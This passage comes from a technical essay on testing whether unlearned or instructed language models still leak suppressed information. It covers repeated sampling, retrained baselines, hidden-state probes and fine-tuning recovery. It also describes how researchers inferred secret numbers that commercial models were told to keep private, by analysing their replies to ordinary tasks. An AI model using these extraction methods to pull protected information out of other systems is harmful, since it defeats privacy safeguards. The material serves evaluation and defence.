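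RULE's near-zero score on TOFU is weaker evidence than it appears, because RULE trained on the same 400 questions used in the test and used entailment both to select its training examples and to score the results. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, RULE started from a BLUR-NPO model and lowered its leak@128 only from 0.79 to 0.68, while the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

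### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet for 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers counted as a leak. Most of these apparent leaks are correct guesses. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. Some entailment judgments may also be too lenient, which would add to the count.

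The excess of a model's leak@k over the retrained model's is therefore more informative than leak@k alone, because a high leak@k is not enough to show that the model retains the information. At k = 128, this excess is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for NPO, so NPO removed about half of it. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model, which weakens the paper's general conclusion that existing methods provide only limited forgetting.

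The purpose of the suppression determines whether lucky guesses matter. If the goal is to prevent insults, every insult counts, so the total leak rate is the relevant measure. If the goal is to make the model forget a fact, correct guesses reveal nothing about the training data when they are no more frequent than those of a model retrained without that fact. A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large model can plant fictitious facts in one copy of a smaller model, leave them out of another, and test the unlearning method on the first, using the second as a baseline.

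### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

Two settings control how randomly a model samples. Temperature makes the token distribution flatter or sharper. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches p.

On TOFU, leakage stayed nearly constant as k grew at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.2, but rose clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1.0. To see why, suppose the shop's model gives a customer's city as York with probability 50%, Hull 30%, Leeds 15% and a refusal 5%, and Leeds is the secret. With top-p at 0.2, York alone meets the threshold, so the model never says Leeds, however many samples a tester draws. At temperature 0.2 and top-p 1.0, Leeds keeps a 0.22% probability, which gives a 25% chance of at least one leak in 128 replies.

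On MUSE, both settings increased leakage, but top-p still had the larger effect. A developer should test at the deployed settings. If users can change them, the developer should also include top-p at 1.0 and the highest available temperature in the test.

### When a clean score means broken answers

The NPO model scored 26% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions at every k and every sampling setting, close to the 25% expected from a single guess. If it had guessed afresh on each attempt, it would have answered about 90% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. The flat score implies that repeated sampling hardly changed which questions the model got right.

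*Leak@k* attributes this to excessive forgetting that disrupted how the model selects answers. The NPO model chose an added fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model often produced gibberish or placeholder symbols, which a judge scored as containing no leak.

A developer should read a sample of the clean replies and test harmless questions on related subjects. If the model fails those too, its low leak rate may come from general damage.

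### When avoiding an answer reveals it

A model can also give fluent answers but avoid the secret so consistently that its absence reveals it. If a model asked for random numbers from 00 to 99 normally produces each one 1% of the time, any particular number has only a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. If exactly one number is missing, the model is almost certainly avoiding it.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found this kind of avoidance in commercial models. The researchers put a secret number in the prompts of eight models and told them to keep it private. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks, such as listing random numbers, and trained a small model to infer the secret from the replies. The best combination of task and inference method recovered every two-digit test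 secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They measured suppression as

1 − (rate at which the model produces the secret)/(chance rate)

A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance predicts, and 1 means it never appears. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95. Most of this correlation came from the difference between models that leaked and models that did not. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, which is uninformative with so few models.

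Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the digits of other numbers in the same prompt, which the models were not told to protect, were inferred only at chance. The other varied the wording of the instruction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits inferred correctly (10% by chance) rose from 5.4% with a brief request for privacy to 64.3% with a long, emphatic policy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

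These secrets were in the prompt, so the results do not show that facts removed by training leak in the same way. But the statistical risk is similar. In the unlearning example, a model retrained without a customer's record would still output Leeds 15% of the time. If Leeds never appears in 100 replies from the unlearned model, an observer who knows the usual rate can infer that someone suppressed it. Fitting the filtered target would create this gap, as would any regularizer that pushes Leeds far below 15%. RULE's score of 0.041, against 0.622 for the retrained model, may be another such gap, but *Leak@k* did not test whether the difference reveals the answers.

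A test that compares a model with a retrained one should therefore look for answers that are too rare as well as too common. Insults contain no secret to infer, so a leak rate far below the reference model's is a success.

### Checking for lost variety

Mode dropping takes fewer samples to detect than a rare leak. Suppose the shop's reference model offers replacements in 30% of its replies. A model that kept this rate would have only a 0.08% chance of offering none in 20 replies. If an acceptable kind of reply appears 5% of the time, about 60 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

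A tester should sort the replies into kinds and compare how often each kind appears before and after training. An average quality score is not enough. For example, the retain scores in *Leak@k* average over 200 sampled answers, so a model that repeated one good answer 200 times could score as well as a model that gave several different good answers. Sorting can also reveal hedges.

Scholten and colleagues measured variety by how little a model's answers to the same question overlap. They reduced leaks by penalizing the entropy of answers to forget-set questions, and used an opposite term on the retain set to preserve variety elsewhere. Without the second term, variety fell on unrelated questions too. The entropy penalty did not help in *Leak@k*'s later test on TOFU, where leak@128 was 0.764 with the penalty and 0.745 with NPO alone.

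### Traces in hidden states

A model can still contain information it should have forgotten, even if its outputs no longer reveal it. At each step, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and an output layer turns that into a score for every token. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the customer lives in Leeds and −1 otherwise, and the output layer adds three times this number to every token's score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the number has no effect on the output, but anyone who can read the hidden state can tell whether the customer lives in Leeds.

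Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this result. If a direction in the hidden state changes all token scores by nearly the same amount, information along that direction has almost no effect on the output. The hidden state can still hold a lot of information along that direction, because the amount does not depend on the output layer. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that unlearning causes it.

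They then looked for such information in unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a new output layer, called a probe, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained the probe on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. On TOFU, nearly every method they tested leaked more through the probes than through the model's own output. In one MUSE example, an NPO model gave a year as 2004, while a probe three layers before the last gave the correct year, 2005.

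RMU, which alters hidden states directly, looked robust in earlier work with simpler probes that chose among fixed options, but it leaked substantially when the probes could write free text. A retrained model would be a useful control here too, because a probe trained on most of the forget set may learn to guess some of the remaining answers.

Fine-tuning is a more practical test of what a model retains. After 75 training steps on a small part of the MUSE forget set, the NPO model's verbatim recall rose from 0.3 to 41.5 out of 100, compared with 56.3 for the original model. To reduce this recovery, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains the model to make its hidden states less useful to the probes. The PARS model's recall rose from 0.9 to 26.8 under the same fine-tuning.

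PARS did much less to reduce leaks under repeated sampling. Its leak@64 was 73.7% on TOFU and 80.6% on MUSE, compared with 75.9% and 90.9% for NPO. The paper's introduction gives an 82.7% reduction for TOFU, which its results table does not support. Hidden traces matter most when outsiders can download or fine-tune the model. If users can only sample replies, the sampled leak rate measures risk more directly.

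### Which failure each test detects

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | An unwanted reply that is still the likeliest | Rarer leaks |
| Repeated sampling | Rare leaks on the tested prompts | Leak rates below about 3/n, and leaks on other prompts |
| Reworded questions | Suppression that works for only one wording | Leaks that need an unusual context |
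| Comparison with a retrained model | Retained knowledge, and avoidance that reveals a secret | Knowledge that does not affect outputs |
| Harmless questions on nearby subjects | Broken answers and excessive refusals | Leaks |
| Frequencies of acceptable replies | Mode dropping and hedging | Leaks too rare to appear in the sample |
| Probes and fine-tuning | Knowledge that training hid but did not remove | How often ordinary users would see a leak |

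### The missing comparison between divergences

No study found so far compares sampled leak rates across divergences in a language model with everything else held equal. Wang, Zi and colleagues fitted the same teacher with forward and reverse KL, but they reported the probability of the stored answer, not how often sampled answers revealed the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared KL with Jensen–Shannon but did not isolate the effect of the forget loss.

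Novello and colleagues counted unwanted samples under several divergences, but in image models. Karimian and colleagues tested image classifiers for deleted private data using membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. Neither result gives a leak rate for text.

A suitable experiment would first train one language model to produce two kinds of unwanted reply, one with a reward just below that of acceptable replies and one with a reward far below it. Copies of this model would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and rewards, and differ only in the regularizer. The regularizers should include reverse KL, forward KL, the α = ½ divergence, Jensen–Shannon and chi-square. Each needs several random seeds, its own range of β, and a check that the code penalizes the intended divergence.

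The experimenter should mainly compare the models at equal leak rates, not equal β. At a total leak rate of 0.5%, 20,000 replies from each model would contain about 100 leaks. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the near-miss shop example, where sarcasm makes up 84% of the leaks under reverse KL and 32% under forward KL. The experimenter should also compare how much of each acceptable kind of reply remains, and repeat the measurements on topics left out of training.

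A second version would give all unwanted replies one reward and all acceptable replies another. The regularizers would then have the same optimum once their leak rates match, so any consistent difference between the trained models would have to come from training.
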